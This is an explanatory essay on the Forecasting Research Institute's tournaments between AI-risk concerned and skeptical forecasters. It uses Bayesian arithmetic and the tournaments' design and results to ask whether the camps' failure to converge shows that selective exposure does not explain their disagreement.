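# Forecasting tournaments between AI risk camps, and what their lack of convergence says about selective exposure

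## The two camps, forecasting tournaments and selective exposure

Well-informed people disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, has paid people with opposing views to forecast this risk, read each other's reasoning and try to change each other's minds. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 participants, in 2022, and a smaller, more intensive study of 22 people in 2023. After months of exchange, the participants' estimates had hardly moved closer together.

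The 2023 study recruited participants from the two ends of the range. The concerned camp put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 10% or more, and the skeptical camp put it below 1%. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, gave typical figures of 25% for the concerned participants and 0.1% for the skeptics, a 250-fold difference.

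The institute recruited domain experts, who had professional knowledge of a risk such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, generalists with a top record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. In the XPT, the experts on average gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Karger suggests that the superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, or that the experts may overrate the dangers they study. By the end of the 2023 study, participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic, so an outsider cannot settle the disagreement by siding with whichever camp has studied the topic.

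### Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same precisely worded events, and the organisers score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. The format exists because ordinary predictions are hard to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that a forecaster who appears to be wrong can always claim that the event almost happened or soon will.

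The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would be out of Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.40² = 0.16 if he stays and 0.60² = 0.36 if he goes. Some versions add the matching square for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

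Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran four yearly forecasting tournaments among five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, the team of the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on some 500 questions. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in teams together.

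Leading in one year is weak evidence of skill by itself, because among thousands of entrants some will lead by luck. Some of the experts whom the project consulted expected the leaders to fall back towards the average a year later, but they did not. In the second year, five teams of twelve superforecasters beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year, and their accuracy held up over hundreds of questions. It is less clear how much of this came from individual talent and how much from working with other top forecasters and being called superforecasters, since the project changed all of these at once.

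The strongest single behavioural predictor of forecasting accuracy was how often a person revised their forecasts. Accurate forecasters also scored high on "actively open-minded thinking", the tendency to seek out evidence against one's own view and give it weight. These traits suggest that superforecasters in the AI exercises would be unlikely to avoid the other side's arguments. But their record comes from questions that typically resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, and nobody has a comparable record on events eighty years away.

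### Scoring a forecast about 2100

Forecasting tournaments work poorly for a question about human extinction by 2100. The answer will come decades too late for anyone to learn from it, and if humans do go extinct, no forecaster can be rewarded for predicting it. Survival would be only weak evidence for the skeptics over the concerned camp. The skeptics' figure implies a 99.9% chance of survival and the concerned camp's implies 75%, so survival is only a third more probable on the skeptics' view.

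Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described the difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Organisers can score questions that resolve soon, but those may have little bearing on long-run danger, while the questions that matter most may take decades to settle. They proposed pursuing both aims by having forecasters answer short-run questions chosen as early warnings of long-run risks. A good early warning has to be both informative and reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would sharply raise estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it makes a poor question because its probability is below 0.001%. A deadly naval skirmish in the South China Sea would raise those estimates much less but is far likelier.

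Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that will not resolve in time. Organisers randomly divide elite forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median answer, which provides feedback within days. This works only if each team expects the other to aim for the truth. Teams that colluded, or that both settled on an obvious, lazy answer, would score well without learning anything, so the rules have to prevent those strategies. Earlier work by Karger and others had found that, on questions that did resolve, forecasts of other people's forecasts were often as accurate as direct ones. Nobody can yet check whether that holds over decades, and Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

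The same paper sketched a "hybrid forecasting-persuasion tournament", from which the XPT grew. Teams explain their forecasts in writing, and each explanation earns the average amount by which it lowers its readers' Brier scores. If an argument moves a reader from 40% to 20% and the event does not occur, the argument earns 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event does occur, it earns 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The formula can't yet be applied to extinction by 2100 because the outcome is unknown. On that question, a tournament can record who changed their forecast and by how much, but not whether the new forecast is more accurate.

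### Adversarial collaboration

The 2022 proposal recommended adversarial collaboration for deep disagreements, and the 2023 study adopted this method. The term comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wanted opponents to design and run research together instead of trading critiques and rejoinders. He first tried it in a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman recalled getting her to agree in advance that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came out as he had predicted, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her view. He did the same when she got him to commit in advance. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", meaning that people can explain a surprise they could not have anticipated.

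The first published protocol, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), reflects that experience. The paper concerns a well-known error, in which people judge a woman with an activist past more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller at all. Ralph Hertwig thought the ambiguous word "and" caused the error in some versions of the problem, and Kahneman disagreed. Under the protocol, an arbiter whom both sides trust controls the data. Beforehand, the opponents name results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and the arbiter records these so that nobody can misremember them later. The opponents also accept that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more, and everyone signs the resulting article. Hertwig's predictions held in the second of the three experiments and failed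 in the third, and he and Kahneman still disagreed at the end.

The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania keeps the core of this approach. Opponents must describe each other's positions in a way each side considers fair, agree in advance on a fair test that could change their minds, and publish jointly whoever wins. Tetlock and Mellers saw tournaments as a natural setting for such bets. In 2014 Tetlock and colleagues predicted that tournaments would make opposing forecasts depolarise faster, but only if the evidence began to "break decisively" for one side.

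Without such evidence, beliefs shift only modestly. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. None said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own. These are self-reports, and they come only from people who had completed or nearly completed a joint project, so they probably make the method look more effective than it is. Kahneman expected even successful collaborations to change few minds. Disagreement that remains after a collaboration is therefore ordinary, and it can persist without either side holding evidence the other has not seen, as it did between Kahneman and Treisman, who shared all their data.

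### Selective exposure and biased evaluation

Selective exposure means seeing mainly the evidence and arguments that favour one side. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (2023) distinguishes two processes that produce it. In the self-initiated process, people seek out material they agree with and avoid the rest. The standard explanation is the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that people find contact with conflicting ideas uncomfortable. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* cites a meta-analysis of 91 studies over 52 years that found strong evidence that people prefer supportive information. A motive to be accurate had a small effect on this preference, which suggests that paying people for accuracy may reduce it but not eliminate it.

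The other process is de facto selectivity, in which people hear mostly one side without avoiding the other. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and David Sears argued in the 1960s that most one-sided exposure is a by-product of education, occupation and social ties, as *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* recounts. A safety researcher whose colleagues all worry about AI will hear the case for worry every working day, however open-minded she is. Superforecasters also learn from their colleagues. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that pushes a crowd's average forecast towards 0 or 1 and helps most when members hold different pieces of information. Teams of superforecasters didn't need it because they had already shared so much of what they knew.

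Both processes concern what reaches a person. People who have seen the same evidence and arguments can also divide because they judge them differently. In a famous study, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 48 undergraduates, some for capital punishment and some against it, mixed evidence on whether it deters crime. Each group readily accepted the findings that supported its view, criticised the others, and became more convinced of its original position. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that polarisation after reading mixed evidence is real but infrequent. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can polarise.

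### Odds, log-odds and likelihood ratios

Some arithmetic makes these differences exact. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old odds by this ratio to give the new odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition, so that independent pieces of evidence simply add up. (Two articles that repeat one argument are not independent, and count once.)

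Take one forecaster from each camp, and let both learn something that both consider ten times more probable if AI catastrophe is coming than if it is not:

| | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 points |
| Log-odds before | −1.10 | −6.91 | 5.81 |
| Probability after | 77% | 1.0% | 76 points |
| Log-odds after | 1.20 | −4.60 | 5.81 |

They have seen the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, yet the gap between their forecasts has tripled in percentage points. It is unchanged in log-odds, because each of them added the same amount, ln 10, or about 2.30.

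Suppose instead that the two forecasters once agreed and now differ only because they read different things. The evidence they don't share must then shift the odds by a total factor of 333, which would take between two and three independent findings as strong as the one in the table. If they exchange that evidence and agree on how strong it is, the gap closes completely. But if the skeptic assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 where the concerned forecaster assigns 10, exchanging the evidence doesn't narrow the gap at all.

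People with very different views on AI risk spent months reading and answering each other and still disagree. Does this show that exposure to different evidence and arguments was not the main cause of their disagreement? If not conclusively, how much of the selective-exposure explanation do the tournaments rule out?

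## The argument from failed convergence

The argument that selective exposure does not explain the disagreement has three premises:

1. If the camps disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence and arguments, showing both camps the same material should bring their estimates much closer together.
2. The tournaments showed both camps the same material.
3. The estimates did not come much closer together.

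It follows that differences in what the camps have seen are not the main cause of their disagreement. The argument is valid, so anyone who still thinks selective exposure is the main cause has to reject a premise. They can do so because "mainly", "showed" and "much closer" can each mean several things.

### The argument in print

Dylan Matthews (2024) made this argument in Vox, two days after the institute published its report on the 2023 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). He wrote that neither unequal access to information nor a lack of contact with opposing views explained the disagreement. If either did, he reasoned, so much exposure to both information and opposing views "would have moved people's beliefs more dramatically". Taken literally, his conclusion goes further than the one above, because it rules out selective exposure even as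 a minor cause, and a small change in beliefs can't establish that.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), based his argument on how well the two sides understood each other rather than on their exposure to opposing arguments. They could summarise each other's key points very well, so he concluded that "some more fundamental problem" must divide them. He described them as having argued with each other for 80 hours, but that figure was the skeptics' median for all their work on the project, including reading and forecasting. The concerned participants' median was 31 hours.

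The institute had designed the study partly to answer this question. Rosenberg and colleagues recount that some readers of the XPT results suspected the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk, while others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview. Peter McCluskey, an XPT participant, admitted that something like this had happened to him. He had spent so long on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic, that he had mostly forgotten smart people could regard recent AI advances as hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

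Rosenberg and colleagues expected that, if poor engagement caused the disagreement, the groups would "agree more" once they had engaged enough to understand each other. Even a slight narrowing would fulfil that prediction, so the test needs a threshold. They report "moderate evidence" in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion against explanations based on weak engagement, unsuitable participants or misunderstanding. Those explanations overlap with selective exposure but are not identical to it.

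Whether the evidence is moderate or strong depends on how surprising the result would be if selective exposure were the main cause. Suppose someone starts out undecided, at 50%, and thinks so little convergence has an 80% chance of occurring if the main cause lies elsewhere. If she gives it only a 10% chance under selective exposure, the result should lower her confidence in selective exposure to 11%. If she instead gives it a 40% chance under selective exposure, because she thinks a few weeks of discussion often fail to get the relevant material across, her confidence should fall only to 33%. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument can be useful without being conclusive.

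### Two forecasters who pool their evidence

A simple model shows why anyone would expect convergence. Two forecasters both start with a 1.8% probability of AI catastrophe, or odds of about 1 to 55. One then sees only evidence for catastrophe, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 18, which raises her odds to roughly 1 to 3, or 25%. The other sees only equally strong evidence against it, which divides his odds by 18 and lowers his probability to about 0.1%. Their probabilities now match those of typical members of the two camps.

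Then they share all their evidence. She divides her odds by 18, he multiplies his by 18, and both return to 1.8%. Her evidence had raised her log-odds from −4.0 to −1.1, and his had lowered his from −4.0 to −6.9. Both shifts were 2.9 in size, so they cancel when each person adds the other's.

The 1.8% is not an estimate of anyone's real starting point. It is the midpoint of the two positions in log-odds, and it comes from assuming that the two bodies of evidence are equally strong. More generally, write L for the shared starting log-odds, a for the weight of her evidence and b for the weight of his:

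- her log-odds before pooling: L + a
- his log-odds before pooling: L − b
- both after pooling: L + a − b

The forecasts determine a + b, the distance between them (about 5.8), but not L. If both had started at 0.5%, her evidence would be stronger than his, and pooling would bring both to about 6%. If both had started at 50%, both would have seen evidence against catastrophe, his much stronger than hers, and pooling would bring both to 0.03%, below either forecast. So the model predicts that the gap will close, but not that the two will meet in the middle.

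Real exchanges are incomplete. Suppose each forecaster takes on only a fraction of the other's evidence, measured in log-odds:

| Fraction taken on | Concerned | Skeptical | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.10% | 333 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.13% | 186 |
| 25% | 14% | 0.21% | 78 |
| 50% | 7.2% | 0.43% | 18 |
| All | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |

The table shows what "much closer" means in numbers. If "main cause" means more than half of the gap in log-odds, a complete exchange should cut the odds ratio from 333 to below 18. The final medians in the 2023 study were 20% and 0.12%, close to the row for 10%.

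However, that row has more than one explanation. Let s be the share of the gap that comes from different exposure, and f the fraction of the missing material that gets across and receives its full weight. The exchange then shrinks the gap by a fraction s × f. The gap would shrink by a tenth if selective exposure explained a tenth of it and all the missing material got across (s = 0.1, f = 1), if selective exposure explained half and a fifth got across (s = 0.5, f = 0.2), or if it explained the whole gap and a tenth got across (s = 1, f = 0.1). These cases cannot be told apart from the forecasts alone. Concluding that s is small requires separate grounds for thinking that f was large, which the second premise has to provide.

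The prediction that pooling closes the gap rests on several assumptions:

- The forecasters have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probability before seeing any of the evidence.
- They agree on likelihoods. Shown the same item, both would assign it the same likelihood ratio.
- The two bodies of evidence are independent. They do not overlap, and once it is settled whether catastrophe is coming, learning one tells you nothing more about the other.
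- Each passes on everything that moved them, including impressions that are hard to put into words.
- Each fully trusts the other, and treats what the other reports as if they had found it themselves.
- Arguments work like evidence. A perfect Bayesian reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows, so an argument containing no new facts would not move her at all. The model has to treat hearing a good argument as a discovery with its own likelihood ratio.
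- Both are forecasting the same event. In a comment on the study, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expects, so his own answer would change fourfold with the wording.
- Both apply Bayes' rule correctly and report what they believe, and nothing else happens meanwhile to change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the participants in their own study shared a common prior. They found it unsurprising that the groups barely changed their views in response to each other's opinions, because the participants "started with different priors" and got little new evidence from discussion and online comments. If so, the model's prediction never applied to these participants, and their failure to converge would be evidence against the model as a description of them, and weaker evidence about what originally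 divided them.

### What selective exposure might explain

Selective exposure might sustain the gap today, might have created it in the past, or might account for part of it. The argument bears very differently on each of these three hypotheses.

If selective exposure sustains the gap, each camp keeps its view only because it still hears mostly one side. Correcting the imbalance should then close the gap, as it does in the model. The argument is strongest against this hypothesis. If the participants really took in each other's material, their continued disagreement is hard to reconcile with it.

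Selective exposure could have caused the gap between the camps even if a few weeks of balanced exposure do not close it. Twins raised apart in Glasgow and Dallas would sound different entirely because of what they heard as children, yet two months in the same flat would not make them sound alike. Years of one-sided reading and conversation might similarly shape which historical comparisons a forecaster uses, how far she trusts a long chain of reasoning and whose judgement she respects. Rosenberg and colleagues found differences of this kind between the camps and suggested professional training as one possible source, alongside personality, social incentives and knowledge of AI. The argument can rule out selective exposure as the origin of the gap only if a few weeks of balanced exposure can undo the effects of years of unbalanced exposure. No published version of the argument includes a defence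 of that premise.

Selective exposure might also be one contributor among several, in which case the argument can at best set an upper limit on its share of the gap. If the gap shrank by a tenth and the exchange conveyed at least half of the missing material, then different exposure explained no more than a fifth of the gap. A better estimate of how much the exchange conveyed would tighten the limit. Only a complete exchange that left the gap unchanged would show that the share is zero.

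The argument also concerns a selected group of skeptics. The 2023 skeptics had all taken part in the XPT a year earlier, and the institute recruited them because their forecasts at the end of it were below 1%. Anyone who began the XPT as a skeptic only because they had not heard the case for concern, and who changed their mind on hearing it, was no longer eligible. The recruits had therefore already been through one round of exposure without being persuaded.

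Alex Lawsen, who took part in the 2023 study, made a version of this point in the comments under the institute's forum post *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He was replying to David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the XPT and had drawn a different lesson from the failed persuasion. Mathers argued that if a long, complicated argument does not move a group of smart people with good forecasting records, the argument is probably not good enough. Lawsen answered that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters is very different evidence from failing to convince those selected for disagreeing with you. His objection applies both to Mathers's lesson about whether the case for concern is any good and to Matthews's lesson about why people disagree about it, because both relied on the same unusual group of skeptics.

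The XPT's organizers did not choose participants for their views on AI, so it is the better guide to experts and superforecasters in general. But its participants had dozens of other questions to answer and engaged less deeply with this one. Neither exercise combined an unfiltered group with an intensive exchange, which limits what either can show about the wider dispute. That dispute has continued. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says that forecasts of catastrophic AI risk still "vary wildly". It contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with an expert forecast of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

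### What it takes to have seen the same material

People can share material in a weak sense, by having access to the same documents, or in a much stronger sense, by understanding and trusting all of it. The argument works only if its first two premises use the same sense. The tournaments clearly gave both camps access to the same documents, but there is little reason to expect access alone to bring their views together. People who understood and trusted all of the same material would almost certainly converge, but it is doubtful that the tournaments brought the camps to that point.

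For example, two doctors might disagree about whether a patient has a tumour. Their only difference is that one has seen a scan that suggests a tumour, and the other has seen a blood test that suggests there is none. If each properly took the other's result into account, they would agree.

Suppose first that the hospital puts both results in a shared folder and neither doctor opens the other's file. The difference in what they have seen still fully explains their disagreement, so making evidence available to both sides doesn't by itself rule out selective exposure. This was a real risk in the XPT. *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander's post about the results, quotes McCluskey's complaint that persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions". McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman abilities.

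The hours spent on the 2023 study are evidence of reading, but participants may have read the material and still missed the part that mattered. The two camps also differed in how many hours they spent and what they read. The institute asked the skeptics to prepare with *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about the stakes of advanced AI, and with related material on AI risk. Most of the skeptics also attended question sessions with specialists. The concerned participants met the opposing case mainly through the skeptics themselves, on the project's forum and in calls.

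A more careful doctor could restate his colleague's finding that there is a shadow on the left lung and that such shadows often mean a tumour. He would pass a test of whether he had understood his colleague, but he might still be unable to tell whether this shadow looks like a tumour or an old scar, which is the judgement that worried his colleague. Rosenberg and colleagues tested the ability to restate by asking each participant, at the end of the study, for the best three arguments on each side. They found that each group's account of the other mostly matched what the other group had written. The researchers allowed that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach.

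Lawsen noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position omitted an argument from the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive and several of them were unlikely. The omission matters because the skeptics' own case was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Someone who assumes survival by default and multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction will get a low probability of extinction, while someone who assumes extinction by default and multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for survival will get a high one. A skeptic could follow every individual argument about AI and still miss that the other side was starting from the opposite default.

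A doctor might instead understand the scan perfectly but believe that the radiologist finds tumours in everyone. An alarming report from such a radiologist would be just as likely if the patient were healthy, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the doctor has no reason to change his mind. Distrust this strong kept the camps from converging on at least one question. The institute asked how participants would revise their forecasts if, by 2030, at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates of the risk. The concerned group would have become much less worried, but the median skeptic would not have changed their forecast at all. Such distrust could be an alternative explanation to selective exposure or one of its effects. The doctor may have good evidence about the radiologist's record, or he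 may have spent his career among colleagues who mocked her.

Finally, suppose that both doctors have read, understood and trusted both results, but each wrongly thinks the other has seen only one. If they still disagree for some reason other than the two results, each will blame the other's ignorance and ignore the disagreement. Once each learns that the other has seen both results, they have a reason to think again, because a competent colleague has reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this in 1976. If two Bayesians have a common prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal.

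The 2023 study partly established this kind of mutual knowledge by having participants summarise each other's views face to face in video calls. But in the final survey, some participants said that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. A participant who believed this could attribute the other side's continued disagreement to misunderstanding, and would have had little reason to revise her own forecast.

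## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran online from June to October 2022 and was the larger of the institute's two exercises. The case against selective exposure depends partly on how much the tournament's experts and superforecasters saw of each other's evidence.

Tetlock and Karger applied for the grant behind the tournament in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a much-quoted table of existential risks, but the numbers were his personal estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what larger groups of experts and forecasters thought. Tetlock's research team told applicants in its recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they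 would compete on both how accurate their forecasts were and how persuasive their reasons were.

### The four stages

The organisers spent about six months defining the questions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from public annoyance to human extinction. In the XPT, extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Every participant had to forecast the main existential risks at several dates up to 2100. They also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

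The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. The organisers put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with other experts from all the fields. Teammates discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the new teammates debated and revised again.
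4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and discussions of other teams, and its members could revise one last time.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and produced more than five million words between them.

Participants discussed the questions with teammates from their own group before they met the other group. Those teammates could supply further reasons for views that most of the team held. If one-sided discussion drives people apart, this stage may have widened the gap between the groups. But the teams were not uniform. McCluskey was a superforecaster who worried about AI, and the expert teams mixed AI specialists with people who studied nuclear weapons, diseases or the climate.

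Each team also wrote a joint rationale summarising its members' main arguments for their different forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, collected the arguments that came up across the teams. Skeptical participants wrote that AI progress might stall without new breakthroughs. They thought it would be extremely hard to kill the millions of people who live in remote places, and that people would see the danger of giving AI control of critical systems and would not do it. Concerned participants pointed out that recent progress had been faster than predicted. They wrote that an AI system might use bioweapons, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They expected people to hand over control of critical systems because it would be much more efficient.

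So the central arguments of both camps were somewhere on the platform, but members of any one team may not have seen all of them.

### What the organisers paid for

For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organisers held money in escrow to pay accuracy bonuses later. To encourage persuasion, they had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners in cash. This was simpler than the scheme in the 2022 proposal, which paid people for an argument only if it made readers' forecasts more accurate. The organisers could also count votes without waiting for long-run questions to resolve. But a teammate can find a comment useful without changing their mind, and may vote for it because it supports what they already thought.

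Participants first gave their own estimates of the long-run risks, including those for 2100, without payment. They then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the relevant field would say, and the organisers rewarded those predictions through reciprocal scoring. The institute's published medians come mainly from the unpaid estimates.

Karger and his colleagues had tested this kind of reward on 1,500 members of the public, who forecast events that would resolve soon. People paid for matching superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-run questions. In the XPT, however, it gave participants much more reason to find out what the other group believed than whether that group was right. An expert who knew that superforecasters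 would answer about 0.4% could collect the reward without knowing their reasons.

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander also considered whether superforecasters gave low estimates because nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. He did not think this explained the results, because most of the prize money depended on other things.

### Who took part

The organisers wrote to university departments, companies, think tanks and their own professional contacts, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Analysts then selected the experts by their publications and work history. The final sample had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. Hadshar swaps the two totals, which must be a slip, because she also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

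The experts and superforecasters had very different backgrounds. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible and often treat AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Such differences in work and social ties can lead to one-sided exposure even if nobody avoids the other side. But the two groups were far from cleanly divided, since most of the experts had averaged no more than about four hours a week on these causes.

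Some evidence suggests that the superforecasters took AI risk seriously from the start. In a survey at intake, participants divided an imaginary $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers and a budget of $50 billion among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of all three. When they answered again after the tournament, AI still came first, except that the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk. Alexander, however, thought that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. Both could be true, because a person can think a risk deserves money without having studied the case for it.

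Karger says that three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and did not expect to enjoy forecasting them. This is self-initiated selective exposure, and a tournament that relies on volunteers cannot measure its effects on the people who decline. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts declined because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. He calls the experts a convenience sample, younger than most people would expect and more closely associated with effective altruism, and does not claim that they represent experts in general.

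### The forecasts

The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%, respectively. The table also shows the medians for other risks, comparing superforecasters with experts in each field.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Difference (points) | Ratio |
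|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0 | 1 |

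The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Among the AI, biological and nuclear risks in the table, that is correct in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates is almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction. Whatever separates the groups is therefore not specific to AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so who had read the case for AI risk cannot fully explain the disagreement.

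On biological risk, the gap between the experts and the superforecasters was larger for more severe events. The experts thought a pandemic that killed 1% of humanity was a little over twice as likely as the superforecasters did. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to work out the yearly danger from new biotechnology. He estimated that the experts' figure was 20 times the superforecasters' for mortality and 140 times for the risk of extinction.

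The groups agreed most where they had past records to forecast from. Their forecasts of extinction from asteroids and similar causes were virtually identical, which Karger takes as evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate every small risk. *The Extinction Tournament* makes a similar observation about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, which both groups mostly forecast by extrapolating from the past. The forecasts fit two explanations of this agreement. One is that public records gave both groups the same evidence, in which case they might also have agreed about AI if they had shared all their evidence about it. The other is that good data leave little room for differences in judgement, and no amount of sharing could have supplied such data about AI.

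The gap on AI extinction also shrinks as the deadline moves back:

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Part of the disagreement was apparently about timing, but forecasters also have little practice distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-5,000 chance. In a separate survey, members of the public gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of some familiar rare events.

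Both groups expected powerful AI. The median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The organisers defined such a system by a long list of abilities. The groups differed much more about what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Even if AI capable of replacing human labour arrived by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100.

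### The people who best predicted others' forecasts

The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of the risk, and the superforecasters and AI experts among them were closer to each other. Hadshar compares the top fifth with everyone else. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the five AI experts had a median of 0.24%. The experts' median was less than 3 times the superforecasters', compared with almost 8 times for the two groups as a whole. For an AI catastrophe, the top-fifth medians were 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts.

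The median comes from only five experts and is just the answer of the person in the middle. It is therefore weak evidence that the people who understood both sides best had largely come to agree on a low figure, or that better mutual understanding would close much of the gap.

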